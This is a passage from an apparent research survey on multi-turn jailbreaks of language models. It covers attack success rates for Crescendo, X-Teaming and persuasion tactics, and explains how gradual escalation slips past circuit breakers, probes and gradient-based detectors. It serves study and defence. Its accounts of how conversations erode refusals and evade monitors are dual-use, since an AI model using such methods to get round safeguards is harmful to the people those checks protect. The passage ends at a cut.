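| Model | X-Teaming, 5 turns | X-Teaming, up to 10 turns | ActorBreaker, 5 turns | ActorBreaker, up to 10 turns |
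|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5 | 90.6 | 32.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9 | 81.1 | 37.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5 | 54.7 | 26.4 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9 | 34.0 | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1 | 18.2 | 13.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8 | 22.0 | 8.2 | 15.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024, so its 80.5% rate is weak evidence about newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest success rate under both attacks at five turns, but its lead over Muse-Glimmer-30B with X-Teaming is about two goals out of 159, which could easily be chance. The extra turns raised the success rate in every case, and with ActorBreaker they nearly doubled it on GPT-5.6 Luna.

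Feng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model from OpenAI. Crescendo reached 3.8% of the HarmBench goals in one attempt, compared with 43.4% on GPT-4o under the same judge. X-Teaming, the most successful of the eight existing attacks they ran without any training, reached 6.3%. The drop in Crescendo's rate suggests real progress, but an attacker that the researchers trained specifically against GPT-6 Astra reached 38.4%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Crescendo reached 14.5%, while an attacker trained the same way reached 66.0% in one attempt and 95.6% in ten.

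A low success rate may therefore mean only that nobody has yet adapted an attack to the model. Feng and colleagues needed many practice conversations with the target to adapt theirs. Few attackers could do the same, and a provider might notice that much hostile traffic. Still, developers who test a new model only with existing attacks will probably overestimate how well it resists a capable attacker.

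Cisco's report covers more models, with Conley and Chang comparing 15 closed models on 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn success rate ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning on lowered Grok's rate to 43.47%, so a setting that users may never see can affect the success rate as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn rate, 2.19%, and a multi-turn rate of 11.16%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18.10% on single-turn prompts to 73.35% on multi-turn attacks. In earlier tests of eight models with downloadable weights, Cisco found multi-turn rates two to ten times as high as single-turn rates, with a maximum of 92.78% for Mistral Large-2.

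All three Amazon models had lower attack success rates in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, so these numbers don't show that more turns always help the attacker. Nova Lite's rate was 34.74 points lower. The two tests used different attacks, so the gap reflects the difficulty of the prompts as well as the effect of conversation. Amazon's models may have been weak against single-turn tricks that the multi-turn test did not use. The multi-turn test also included role-play and other strategies besides escalation. Crescendo had the lowest average rate of the five strategies that Conley and Chang analysed, at 20.04%.

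Cisco also uses an unusual unit, counting each attack separately even when several occur in the same conversation. Its 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation. If every conversation contained that many, a success rate of 11.16% per attack against Claude Opus 4.5 could mean that anywhere from 11% to 54% of conversations had at least one success, depending on whether the successes cluster in the same conversations.

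### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Several of these tests included GPT-5.4, and its results show how far a rate can move while the model stays the same.

| Test | Attack | What counts as one trial | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Crescendo | One conversation per HarmBench goal | 9.4% |
| Conley and Chang | Several strategies | One attack within a conversation | 24.68% |
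| Feng and colleagues | Their own, trained against GPT-5.4 | One conversation per HarmBench goal | 53.5% |
| Feng and colleagues | Their own, trained against GPT-5.4 | Up to ten conversations per HarmBench goal | 91.8% |

Cisco's 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Wei and colleagues' 13.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna do not show that Claude is safer, because the two tests used different attacks, goals and units. Comparisons within one test are more reliable if the gap is larger than chance would explain, but they still depend on the attack. In Wei and colleagues' results, for example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does worse than Muse-Glimmer-30B against X-Teaming and slightly better against ActorBreaker.

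The tests also differ in their targets. Conley and Chang measured models without the content filters that a finished product might add, so a model with a high rate in Cisco's test could still belong to a well-protected product. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results for closed models may include the effect of safeguards the provider runs alongside the model. Cisco sells AI security products, which gives it some interest in finding weaknesses, but Feng and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, found higher rates with their trained attacker.

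For the most dangerous subjects, there may be no published success rate. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, a July 2026 article in The Next Web based on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. The article also gives a range of success rates from 8% to 88%, but this matches the range in Cisco's May report, which covered many kinds of harm, so it can't be taken as a success rate for biological weapons. The article doesn't give the number of failed attempts in the biological tests, so readers can't tell how often such attacks work.

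Even a low success rate may be worrying when the harm is this severe. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the provider noticed and intervened first. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has intervened by banning the accounts of users who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, in conversations where experts judged some of the answers dangerously accurate.

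## Why refusals learned from single requests miss the whole conversation

A gradual-escalation attack may never contain a request of the kind that refusal training teaches a model to decline. That is the usual explanation for the success rates in the previous section. It is roughly right, but it bundles together four claims that need different kinds of support:

1. The harm in a conversation can belong to the turns taken together, even if no single turn is harmful.
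2. A model has to permit the individual steps, because refusing them would mean refusing ordinary users.
3. Models learn to refuse mainly from single requests that are openly harmful.
4. What they learn from those requests does not carry over to harm that a conversation reaches gradually.

If all four claims hold, a model can refuse every direct request in a test and still give the same harmful answers at the end of a conversation. The claims about added-up harm and about ordinary users rest almost entirely on logic. The claim about training describes current practice, which developers could change. The last claim is the most uncertain because it depends on how neural networks generalise.

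### A secret given away one bit at a time

Suppose an assistant holds a secret number from 1 to 1,024 and must not reveal it. A filter checks each reply and blocks any that reveals more than two bits of information, where one bit halves the remaining possibilities. Since 1,024 is $2^{10}$, the full number contains ten bits, so the filter blocks the answer to "What is the number?"

A patient user asks instead whether the number is above 512. Either answer rules out half of the candidates and reveals exactly one bit, so the filter lets it through. The next question splits the remaining 512 candidates in half, and so on. The number of candidates left after $t$ answers is

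$$N_t = \frac{1024}{2^t},$$

so ten answers leave only one. The filter never fires, and it hasn't malfunctioned either, since every reply stayed within the limit.

A stricter limit on each answer doesn't fix this design. The less likely answer to a yes-or-no question always reveals at least one bit, so a limit below one bit would block every question about the number unless the user already knew the answer. The filter would have to block both answers, because blocking only the less likely one would reveal it. A filter that kept a running total could stop the user after two bits, with 256 candidates left, but it would need a memory of the conversation.

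Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, apply the same reasoning to dangerous knowledge. They measure a leak by how far it raises an attacker's belief in the correct answer, from $p_0$ before the exchange to $p_1$ after it:

$$\text{leak} = p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The formula includes the factor $p_1$ because a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is much less useful to an attacker than a rise from 10% to 90%. With logarithms to base 2, the leak in the number game is only about 0.16 after five answers, but it reaches 2 after eight, 4.5 after nine and 10 after ten. The last two answers account for most of the leak, although every answer halves the number of candidates. Someone who looked only at the end of the game might blame the tenth answer, which would have been almost useless without the other nine.

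Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a defence limits each reply to an expected leak of $\varepsilon$, then $k$ replies leak at most $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for the dependence between replies. With a limit of two bits per reply, the bound for ten replies is at least 20 bits, so it doesn't protect a ten-bit secret. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) show that an attacker who wants an error rate of at most $\delta$ needs at least $\log(1/\delta)/I$ queries, where $I$ is the information leaked per query. Halving the leak therefore doubles this minimum but doesn't make the attack impossible. In their experiments with several kinds of attack on seven models, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, and a few dozen when they could also read the model's full reasoning.

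Real knowledge can leak in this way too. Glukhov and colleagues had an attacker model break multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry into innocent-looking sub-questions. The attacker put these to a larger model behind a filter that checked both questions and answers, then combined what it had learned. With one attacker model, the measured leakage on the biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, the method that keeps rewriting a single prompt. The attack also set off the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack against 1.15. In chemistry, the advantage was statistically significant with another attacker model but not with this one. The experiment supports the claim that permitted answers can add up to forbidden knowledge. It doesn't test whether earlier answers weaken later refusals, because the sub-questions were self-contained, which makes this decomposition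 rather than gradual escalation.

### Couldn't a filter just read the final answer?

Unlike most gradual-escalation attacks, the number game ends with a reply of just "yes" or "no". A successful Crescendo conversation usually ends with an obviously harmful reply. Glukhov and colleagues also make this point, and suggest that output filters could greatly limit such attacks.

This is a good objection. An attack counts as a success only if a judge has read the output and found it harmful, so a monitor that read replies as well as the judge does would catch many of the successes in the previous section. The monitor's job is harder, because the judge is given the attacker's goal and doesn't have to find harmful conversations in mostly harmless traffic. The monitor would also miss harmful answers that a user can assemble from several harmless-looking replies. Even so, the objection limits the claim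 about added-up harm to only some attacks. In many others, the harm is plain by the end, and the question is why the target model wrote it.

The toy filter fails because it reads only one reply and has no memory, so giving it more of the conversation to read would fix the problem. The target model already has the whole conversation in its context, along with each word of the harmful answer as it writes it, and still continues. Either it processes the conversation as harmless, or it registers the harm in some way and complies anyway.

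### Why the steps have to stay permitted

A model could refuse earlier, before the harmful answer is in reach, but it would then also refuse innocent users. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this with a simple defence that returns the model's real reply with some probability and an empty reply otherwise. If each of ten replies could reveal one bit of information, and the total must stay within two bits, the defence could return the real reply only a fifth of the time. A user with an innocent question about the same subject would get an empty reply four times out of five.

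A cleverer defence could do better than random silence, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that keeps the expected leak below a fixed level limits how much a harmless user can learn. The user can still learn a great deal if the knowledge they want is different from the forbidden knowledge, but the closer the two are, the less the defence can let them learn. In the library example, a student who asks how novelists mislead their readers can get a full answer, because it reveals almost nothing about one particular ending. A student who asks how this novel misleads its readers can be told less, because a good answer helps identify the murderer.

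The opening turns of a gradual-escalation attack tend to resemble the student's general question, so refusing them would protect very little. The later steps are harder because a harmless user and an attacker want much the same information, and a model can't help one without helping the other.

### What counts as multi-turn data

Much of the published safety data consists of single requests, as the first section showed. Some developers now include conversations in safety training, and a later section covers what that achieves. But conversations with several turns don't necessarily escalate, so multi-turn data can still lack examples of harm that builds up.

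The safety tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) score individual turns rather than whole conversations. For each category of harm, Beam's developers use 100 ordinary conversations, 40 of which have several turns (three on average). Each multi-turn conversation includes at least one turn that the developers class as harmful. They score each reply by how harmful its own turn is and whether the model refused. The tests therefore don't cover conversations in which every turn is acceptable but the whole is not.

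Beam's training data may differ from these tests. But developers who measured safety only with such tests could get excellent multi-turn results and miss a weakness to gradual escalation. The tests are useful for checking whether a model keeps refusing openly harmful requests in the middle of a conversation.

### How much carries over from single requests

*TRACE* (the method that trains on 400 single requests) offers some theoretical support for the claim that refusals don't carry over to gradual harm. It comes with a proof that a low training loss does not by itself limit the risk over a conversation. The loss depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to the replies in its training data. Two models can give those replies the same probabilities and still differ everywhere else. In a conversation of $T$ turns, one can then give an unsafe reply every time while the other never does.

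This proves less than it might seem to. It applies to any training on a finite set of examples, including multi-turn examples, and it shows only that failure is possible. A second result in *TRACE* is more informative, because it gives conditions under which single-request training does protect a conversation. Suppose that

- training makes unsafe words $e^{\Delta}$ times less likely in the replies to its own requests;
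- a conversation with the same harmful intent as one of those requests changes the chance of unsafe words by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, both before and after training;
- a share $\rho$ of the original risk occurs at points in the conversation that have such a counterpart in the training data.

If training makes nothing worse at the other points, then

$$R \le \left[1 - \rho\left(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}\right)\right] B,$$

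where $R$ is the expected number of unsafe replies in the conversation and $B$ adds up the chances of unsafe words that the model had before training, at the same points in the same conversations. Suppose training makes unsafe words 20 times less likely, context changes the odds by a factor of up to three, and 80% of the risk has a counterpart. The bound is then 56% of $B$, so most of the twentyfold improvement has disappeared from the guarantee. If context can change the odds by a factor of five, the guarantee disappears altogether, because $5^2$ is more than 20. On this account, gradual escalation works by leading the model to a context far from any request it was trained on, even though the intent is the same.

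Protection learned from single requests carries over to whole conversations, but only in part. *TRACE* trained five open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, only on single requests. This reduced the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks to 28.98%, compared with 52.81% for earlier methods.

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, measured the gap on 132 harmful scenarios. They first put the whole goal to each model in one message. Then a simulated user pursued the same goal over several turns, following a plan and basing each message on the model's earlier replies. The harm scores, in percent, were:

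| Target model | Whole goal in one message | Same goal over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85 | 86.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 42.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00 | 14.39 |

GPT-5-mini, the only commercial model of the three, did much better than the two small open models, which suggests that the gap can shrink. But it would have scored perfectly on a test of single requests.

The size of the gap partly reflects how Guo and colleagues chose the scenarios. They kept only goals that break naturally into at least three stages, and they rewrote more than half of the harmful scenarios in their full collection, often to meet such criteria. Such goals are easier to pursue in conversation almost by design. Some of the simulated user's messages would also worry a careful reader on their own, so the results don't isolate the effect of gradual escalation.

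In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,136 harmful instructions, each both as a single message and as several shorter ones with the same words. Splitting the text into turns changed how safely models responded. They attribute this to a mismatch between a model's broad early training, which covers nearly every way of arranging text, and its safety training, which covers only a few. However, the instructions also asked for replies in a cipher, Welsh or Tamil, and none of the conversations escalated. The experiment shows that refusals can depend on the layout of a request, a much simpler weakness than the one Crescendo exploits.

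### Circuit breakers

Perhaps the problem is training a model to recognise requests at all. An attacker can reach a harmful answer in many ways, but the answer itself varies much less. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed a defence around this idea in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*.

Inside a language model, each token becomes a long list of numbers called a representation, which the network updates layer by layer. (The lists in Llama-3-8B, the main model here, have 4,096 numbers.) A circuit breaker changes the representations that go with harmful text so that the model can't continue it coherently. Training starts with two copies of the model, one of them frozen. On harmful text, it minimises

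$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(r_{\text{frozen}},\, r_{\text{new}})\bigr),$$

where $r_{\text{frozen}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the two copies' representations of the same text. The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the new representation away from the old one until they have nothing in common. On ordinary text, a second loss penalises any distance between the two copies, which keeps the model useful. When the finished model starts to write something harmful, its internal state gets scrambled and it produces a refusal or gibberish.

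For much of the harmful text, Zou and colleagues removed the user's request and kept only the harmful answer, so that the circuit breaker would respond to what the model was writing, regardless of how the user had prompted it. They argued that the representation behind a harmful output doesn't depend on the attack that elicits it, so the defence should also work against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

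On single requests, the average success rate against Llama-3-8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten test conditions. Leaving out the one condition that involved no attack raises the 3.8% only to 4.1%. In the hardest conditions, the attackers could tamper with the model's internal numbers or write the start of its reply. The drawback was a small rise in refusals, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on a sample of real user conversations.

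The low average probably makes the defence look somewhat stronger than it is. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to one of the attacks and raised its success rate to 100%. That attack alters the numbers that represent the input, which an ordinary user of a chat product cannot do, so the result is limited evidence about conversations. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

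### Crescendo against circuit breakers

A Microsoft team that included two of Crescendo's inventors then tested the defence in conversation (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*). They ran an automated version of Crescendo 20 times on each of ten harmful goals, against both the original Llama-3-8B and the version with circuit breakers. Each run allowed up to ten turns and up to ten retracted messages. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the protected one.

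Comparing 54.2% with the earlier 3.8% exaggerates the contrast, because the two studies used different goals, judges and budgets. It is fairer to compare how much the defence reduced successful attacks within each study. The difference is still very large, since circuit breakers removed about 90% of the successes in the single-turn tests and about 16% of them against Crescendo.

The results varied a good deal by goal. For one goal, the circuit breakers cut the attack's success rate from 55.6% to 7.1%. For another, the attack succeeded slightly more often against the protected model (62.5%) than against the original (52.9%). If all 20 runs had been scored, each rate would be a multiple of 5%. None of them is, so some runs probably dropped out of the count. With at most 20 runs per goal, differences of ten points may well be chance. The automated judge's verdicts also sometimes differed from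 the researchers', so for the detailed analysis the researchers carried out five attacks by hand and checked that each one met their criteria for success.

Tests confirmed that the protected model did not fulfil these requests when asked directly. In one case it answered with a long run of gibberish, which means the circuit breaker had fired. The breaker worked, but the conversation somehow did not trigger it.

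### The same answer with more history

To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues took the final harmful answer from each of the five conversations and gave it back to the model, first with only the last user message before it, then with the last two turns, and so on up to the full conversation. Each time, they recorded the model's representations of the answer. Because the answer's text stayed the same, any change in the representations had to come from the conversation history.

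They read these representations with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. They trained one probe for each version of the model on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless examples from the circuit-breaker data. Each probe correctly classified at least 99.7% of the single-turn examples held out from training.

In both models, adding more history generally led the probes to class fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, and the sharpest drop usually came with the first extra turn. One of the five goals did not show that early drop, possibly because the training examples covered its subject poorly. When the researchers replaced the history with a blunt request for the same content, the share of tokens classed as harmful rose considerably in every case.

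This contradicts the assumption behind circuit breakers that the representation of a harmful answer doesn't depend on how the user obtained it. In the library example, the sentence that names the murderer would look like a forbidden spoiler after "Who did it?", but like literary analysis after a long discussion of the author's tricks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens at every turn. No message brings in openly harmful context, so the model's internal representations stay in a region associated with harmless text, and it complies. By the last turn, the model has all the context it needs to write the harmful answer but still represents that answer as benign.

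Two more experiments looked at which parts of the history were responsible. In the first, the researchers flattened the transcript by putting the entire conversation, including the model's replies, into one user message. The probe results were nearly identical, and four of the five attacks still worked. The labels that mark some text as the model's own therefore made little difference here. This complicates the simple story about turns, since the flattened attack *is* a single request, just a very long one. What the training data lacked may have been harmful answers in a long and innocent context, whether or not that context had turns. (The flattened version is not much use to an attacker, who would first have to supply the model's half of the conversation.)

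In the second experiment, the researchers masked the model's earlier replies so that they could not directly influence how it processed the final answer. For some goals, the probes then classed more of the answer as harmful, which suggests that the model's own replies had helped make it look benign. For others, the masking had a much smaller effect, and the user's messages seem to have been the main reason the answer looked benign.

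Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that a probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, and harmfulness may be only part of that. The harmless set included instructional conversations, so a probe might have learned to associate a patient, explanatory style with harmlessness. The experiments also cover only five conversations, one attack and two closely related models. They establish that single-turn notions of harm can stop working in a conversation, but a probe can't show that the model itself "thinks" the answer is harmless.

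Zou and colleagues also tried stopping a model whenever a probe flagged a token of its reply, and this worked nearly as well as circuit breakers on single requests. Their better-performing probe had the same design as the probes that stopped detecting harm in the Microsoft study. A monitor that reads the target model's internal state may therefore miss the same harm the model misses, while a separate model that reads the text won't necessarily do so.

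### A detector that reads only the user

Sheta and colleagues asked a similar question about a different signal. As section two described, they found that a detector of unsafe prompts could not distinguish successful Crescendo attacks from ordinary conversations. How the detector works helps explain why.

The detector, GradSafe, uses gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which training would adjust a model's weights to make some text more likely. GradSafe adds the word "Sure" to a prompt $x$ and computes the gradient for that word, using only the weights that matter most for safety. Unsafe prompts tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine between the new gradient and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$, the average for a set of known unsafe prompts:

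$$S(x) = \cos\bigl(\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}(x, \text{"Sure"}),\ g_{\text{unsafe}}\bigr).$$

GradSafe takes one prompt at a time, so Sheta and colleagues applied it to every run of $W$ consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

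The detector performed much worse on real conversations than on artificial ones. With $W=3$, it separated 537 attacks by human writers from 183 harmless conversations with an AUC of 0.98, but a language model had written the harmless conversations, and they were short, polite and on safe subjects. Against 2,000 real user conversations of similar length to the attacks, the AUC fell to 0.76. The threshold that had wrongly flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

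These were the easier attacks. On the successful Crescendo conversations, the AUC for runs of three messages fell to 0.31, well below chance, so the users in these attacks looked safer than ordinary users. This may be because ordinary users write about upsetting subjects, test the model's limits and use crude language, while Crescendo's messages are neutral and rather formal.

The study also contains an accidental comparison between direct and gradual requests. It began with 200 goals, but 51 of the runs crashed. The researchers stored the goal itself as a single message in place of each missing conversation, and rightly left these out of their main results. With single-message scoring, the AUC is 0.586 for all 200 and 0.502 for the 149 real conversations, which implies about 0.83 for the 51 direct requests. The same detector therefore recognised harmful goals fairly well when they were stated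 directly, but did no better than chance on conversations that approached them gradually.

More history did not help on Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the study. Against the human-written attacks, the AUC was 0.81 for single messages and 0.74 for all the user's messages together. Sheta and colleagues think that harmless messages dilute the signal from the few suspicious ones. They tried three ways of correcting for this, including a new reference direction built from multi-turn attacks, but none improved on the basic version. The explanation may not apply to other models, since the full set of messages worked best on Qwen2.5-7B, with an AUC of 0.59.

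The detector never read the model's replies, where the harmful content usually appears in a Crescendo attack. Sheta and colleagues chose this restriction to stop an attack before the model wrote anything harmful. Their results are good evidence that a defence trained on single prompts can fail when it reads only the user's side, but they don't show how well the same signal would work with the whole conversation.

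### Signs that the model does register the harm

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* seriously challenges the view that a model processes the whole conversation and finds it harmless. The study examined three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters under three attacks, including Crescendo, and looked for a direction in each model's internal space that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. The separation got clearer as the conversations went on and was clearest when the model had the full history, which is nearly the opposite of what Bullwinkel and colleagues found.

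Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the tokens of the model's answer, using probes they had trained on single-turn examples. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* examined the end of the user's message, and its clearest results came from directions fitted to multi-turn attacks. Both findings can be true. A network may contain enough information to identify an escalating conversation, while the features it learned to associate with harmful requests don't respond to it. If so, the model didn't learn to use that information during refusal training.

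The same study found only a weak relation between the direction for harmfulness and the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. A model might therefore detect harm without refusing. But the evidence is correlational, and the second direction is a rough stand-in for refusal. The late messages in an attack may also be more explicit, which would make them easier to separate whether or not the model used the difference.

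Reasoning models offer another way to study this because they write out their reasoning before they reply. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (2026) ran 450 conversations of 15 turns each with three small reasoning models, and labelled the reasoning and the reply separately as safe or unsafe. One of the models, from the Qwen family, had a marked tendency to reason safely and then give an unsafe reply. Better recognition of harm would not be enough to fix this kind of failure. However, all the conversations used the same scenario, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determines its answer, and the pattern may be a quirk of small models.

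## How a model's earlier answers shape its next one

A simpler explanation for gradual escalation, which doesn't involve internal representations, is that granting a small request makes a model more likely to grant a larger one. Russinovich and colleagues compared this to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology when they introduced Crescendo, and the Foot-in-the-Door attack is named after the same effect. Experiments show that earlier compliance can make later compliance much more likely, but the reason is less clear. The model's own agreement might matter, or it might be enough that the context contains a lot of relevant text, whoever wrote it.

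### The effect in people

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in California and asked a few questions about the soap they used at home. Three days later they asked the same women to let a team of men spend two hours listing the products in their cupboards. About 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who received only the second call. In another group, the first call only introduced the caller's organisation, and 28% agreed to the visit, so most of the difference came from having done the small favour of answering questions.

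Later studies found a weaker effect on average. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of only 0.17 between a small first request and later agreement, even under the best conditions, compared with about 0.32 in Freedman and Fraser's experiment. If half of all participants say yes, a correlation of 0.17 means that the small first request raises agreement from about 41% to 58%. The technique worked only for requests with a prosocial purpose. Offering an incentive with the first request affected the result, but the length of the delay before the second request did not.

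In *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) reviewed six processes that the technique may set off. One is self-perception, in which people conclude from their own behaviour that they are the kind of person who helps. Another is reactance, the urge to resist pressure, which works against the technique. Burger argued that the outcome depends on how these processes combine. Researchers who explain a jailbreak by the foot-in-the-door effect are therefore relying on one that is small, works under limited conditions and has no single agreed cause.

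### The Wharton experiments

The most direct tests on language models are in *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), by a group at the Wharton School and the psychologist Robert Cialdini. They tried seven persuasion tactics on GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations. The user asked the model either to insult them or to explain how to make a regulated drug. In the foot-in-the-door condition, which the researchers call "commitment", the user first made a milder request of the same kind. For the insult, the user asked the model to call them a bozo, and then a jerk.

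A follow-up, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested three newer models that reason before they answer. The compliance rates for the commitment condition, in percent, were:

| Models | Final request | Asked directly | After a milder request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | An insult | 18.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Making a regulated drug | 0.7 | 100.0 |
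| Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash | Making a regulated drug | 47 | 83 |

These effects are larger than the usual effect in people. Measured as a correlation, as in the meta-analysis, the effect is about 0.38 for the newer models and about 0.83 for GPT-4o mini with the insult.

The direct request is a poor control because it removes the whole earlier exchange, not only the model's compliance. Freedman and Fraser dealt with this problem by including a group that received only an introductory call.

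The first Wharton study contains something similar in its test of another tactic, time pressure. In the control conversations for that test, the user asked for help with an unspecified task and mentioned that there was no hurry. The model agreed to help, and the user then made the same final request, word for word. The model gave the insult 13.2% of the time, slightly less often than when asked directly. A friendly exchange was therefore not enough to get the insult, and the milder insult seems to have made the difference. But the model explained how to make the drug 47.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% when asked directly. A general offer of help produced almost half of the effect before the model had granted any request about chemistry.

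*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) uses controls that would improve tests of the foot-in-the-door effect. It studies the opposite tactic, in which the user makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for something smaller. One group of its conversations starts with a harmless factual question on the same topic, to test whether any completed exchange changes the answer to the next request. Another starts with a refused request on a different topic.

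The newer Wharton study is better in other ways. The researchers drew six substances systematically from official lists, ran 18,000 conversations for each tactic, and checked their automated judge against human raters. They chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, so the 47% is not a typical rate of compliance with dangerous requests. It also includes partial answers, which named ingredients but left out details such as quantities.

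Across all seven tactics, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Commitment added 36 percentage points, while the other six added about 12 on average. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the tactics, because the size of each effect depended heavily on the wording. The comparison also favours commitment, which added a whole exchange while most of the other tactics changed only a detail of one message.

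Persuasion seems to affect some models much more than others. In a pilot test on GPT-4o, the larger relative of GPT-4o mini, 22 of the 49 comparisons were uninformative because the model either always complied or never did. In the rest, the seven tactics together raised compliance only from 23% to 33%. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that newer models comply much less often when they detect a persuasion tactic. A milder request may be harder to detect than flattery or false urgency because it contains no persuasive language.

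### The context as evidence

There is a statistical reason to expect a model that has complied with doubtful requests to comply again. A language model predicts how a text continues based on what kind of text it appears to be so far. If the assistant in a transcript has already granted several doubtful requests, the transcript is probably from a conversation where it grants the next one too.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, put this idea into mathematics. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues of MT-JailBench.) They studied models that accept images as well as text, and attacks that fill the context with demonstrations, which are example requests paired with harmful responses. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful mode $h$ and a safe mode $s$. Before any demonstrations, the harmful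 mode has a small probability $\lambda$. Let $L_k$ be the log-odds of the harmful mode after $k$ demonstrations, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the safe mode. Bayes' rule then gives

$$L_k = L_0 + e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_k, \qquad e_i = \log\frac{P_h(d_i)}{P_s(d_i)}.$$

The starting point $L_0$ is $\log(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$, which safety training pushes far below zero. $P_h(d_i)$ and $P_s(d_i)$ are the probabilities of demonstration $d_i$ under the harmful and the safe mode, given the demonstrations before it. Each $e_i therefore measures how strongly $d_i$ favours the harmful mode. These values add up on the log-odds scale, and a demonstration equally probable under both modes adds nothing.

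Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a compliant continuation start at 1 to 1,000 and each earlier compliance adds 1.2 to the natural log-odds. The log-odds start at $\log(1/1000) \approx -6.91$. After six compliances, they are $-6.91 + 6 \times 1.2 = 0.29$, or odds of about 1.34 to 1, a probability of 57%.

| Earlier compliances | Log-odds | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.91 | 0.1% |
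| 2 | −4.51 | 1.1% |
| 4 | −2.11 | 10.8% |
| 6 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 8 | 2.69 | 94% |

Each compliance multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 3.3, but the probability hardly moves at first and then rises steeply. A developer who tested this imaginary model after two compliances would find it almost as safe as at the start. The simple sum probably overstates the effect, since replies in the same conversation tend to overlap. Zhang and colleagues subtract a correction for each pair of similar demonstrations. If the correction were 0.1 per pair, the 15 pairs among six compliances would lower the probability from 57% to 23%.

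By the same formula, if a refusal subtracted as much as a compliance adds, one refusal alongside the six compliances would reduce the probability from 57% to 29%. This may be partly why Crescendo removes refused messages from the conversation. Similarly, *CHARM* (2026), a benchmark for models that play fictional characters, found that GPT-4o declined questions outside its character's world much more often if it had just answered "No" to a question that checked whether it recognised the limit. *CHARM* cautions that the model may only have been staying consistent with its "No", rather than understanding the role better.

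Zhang and colleagues use the same principle as a defence, adding safe demonstrations to the context as counter-evidence. Adding eight demonstrations to every request lowered a small model's average score on ordinary tasks from 72.1 to 70.4, so they add demonstrations only when a separate detector flags the input as suspicious.

The evidence that models have two modes is weaker. When one model's internal states were recorded under different contexts and grouped, two clusters described the data better than one, three or four. But differences between the contexts could produce two clusters even if the model doesn't infer anything about modes.

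### Why harmless answers should count for little

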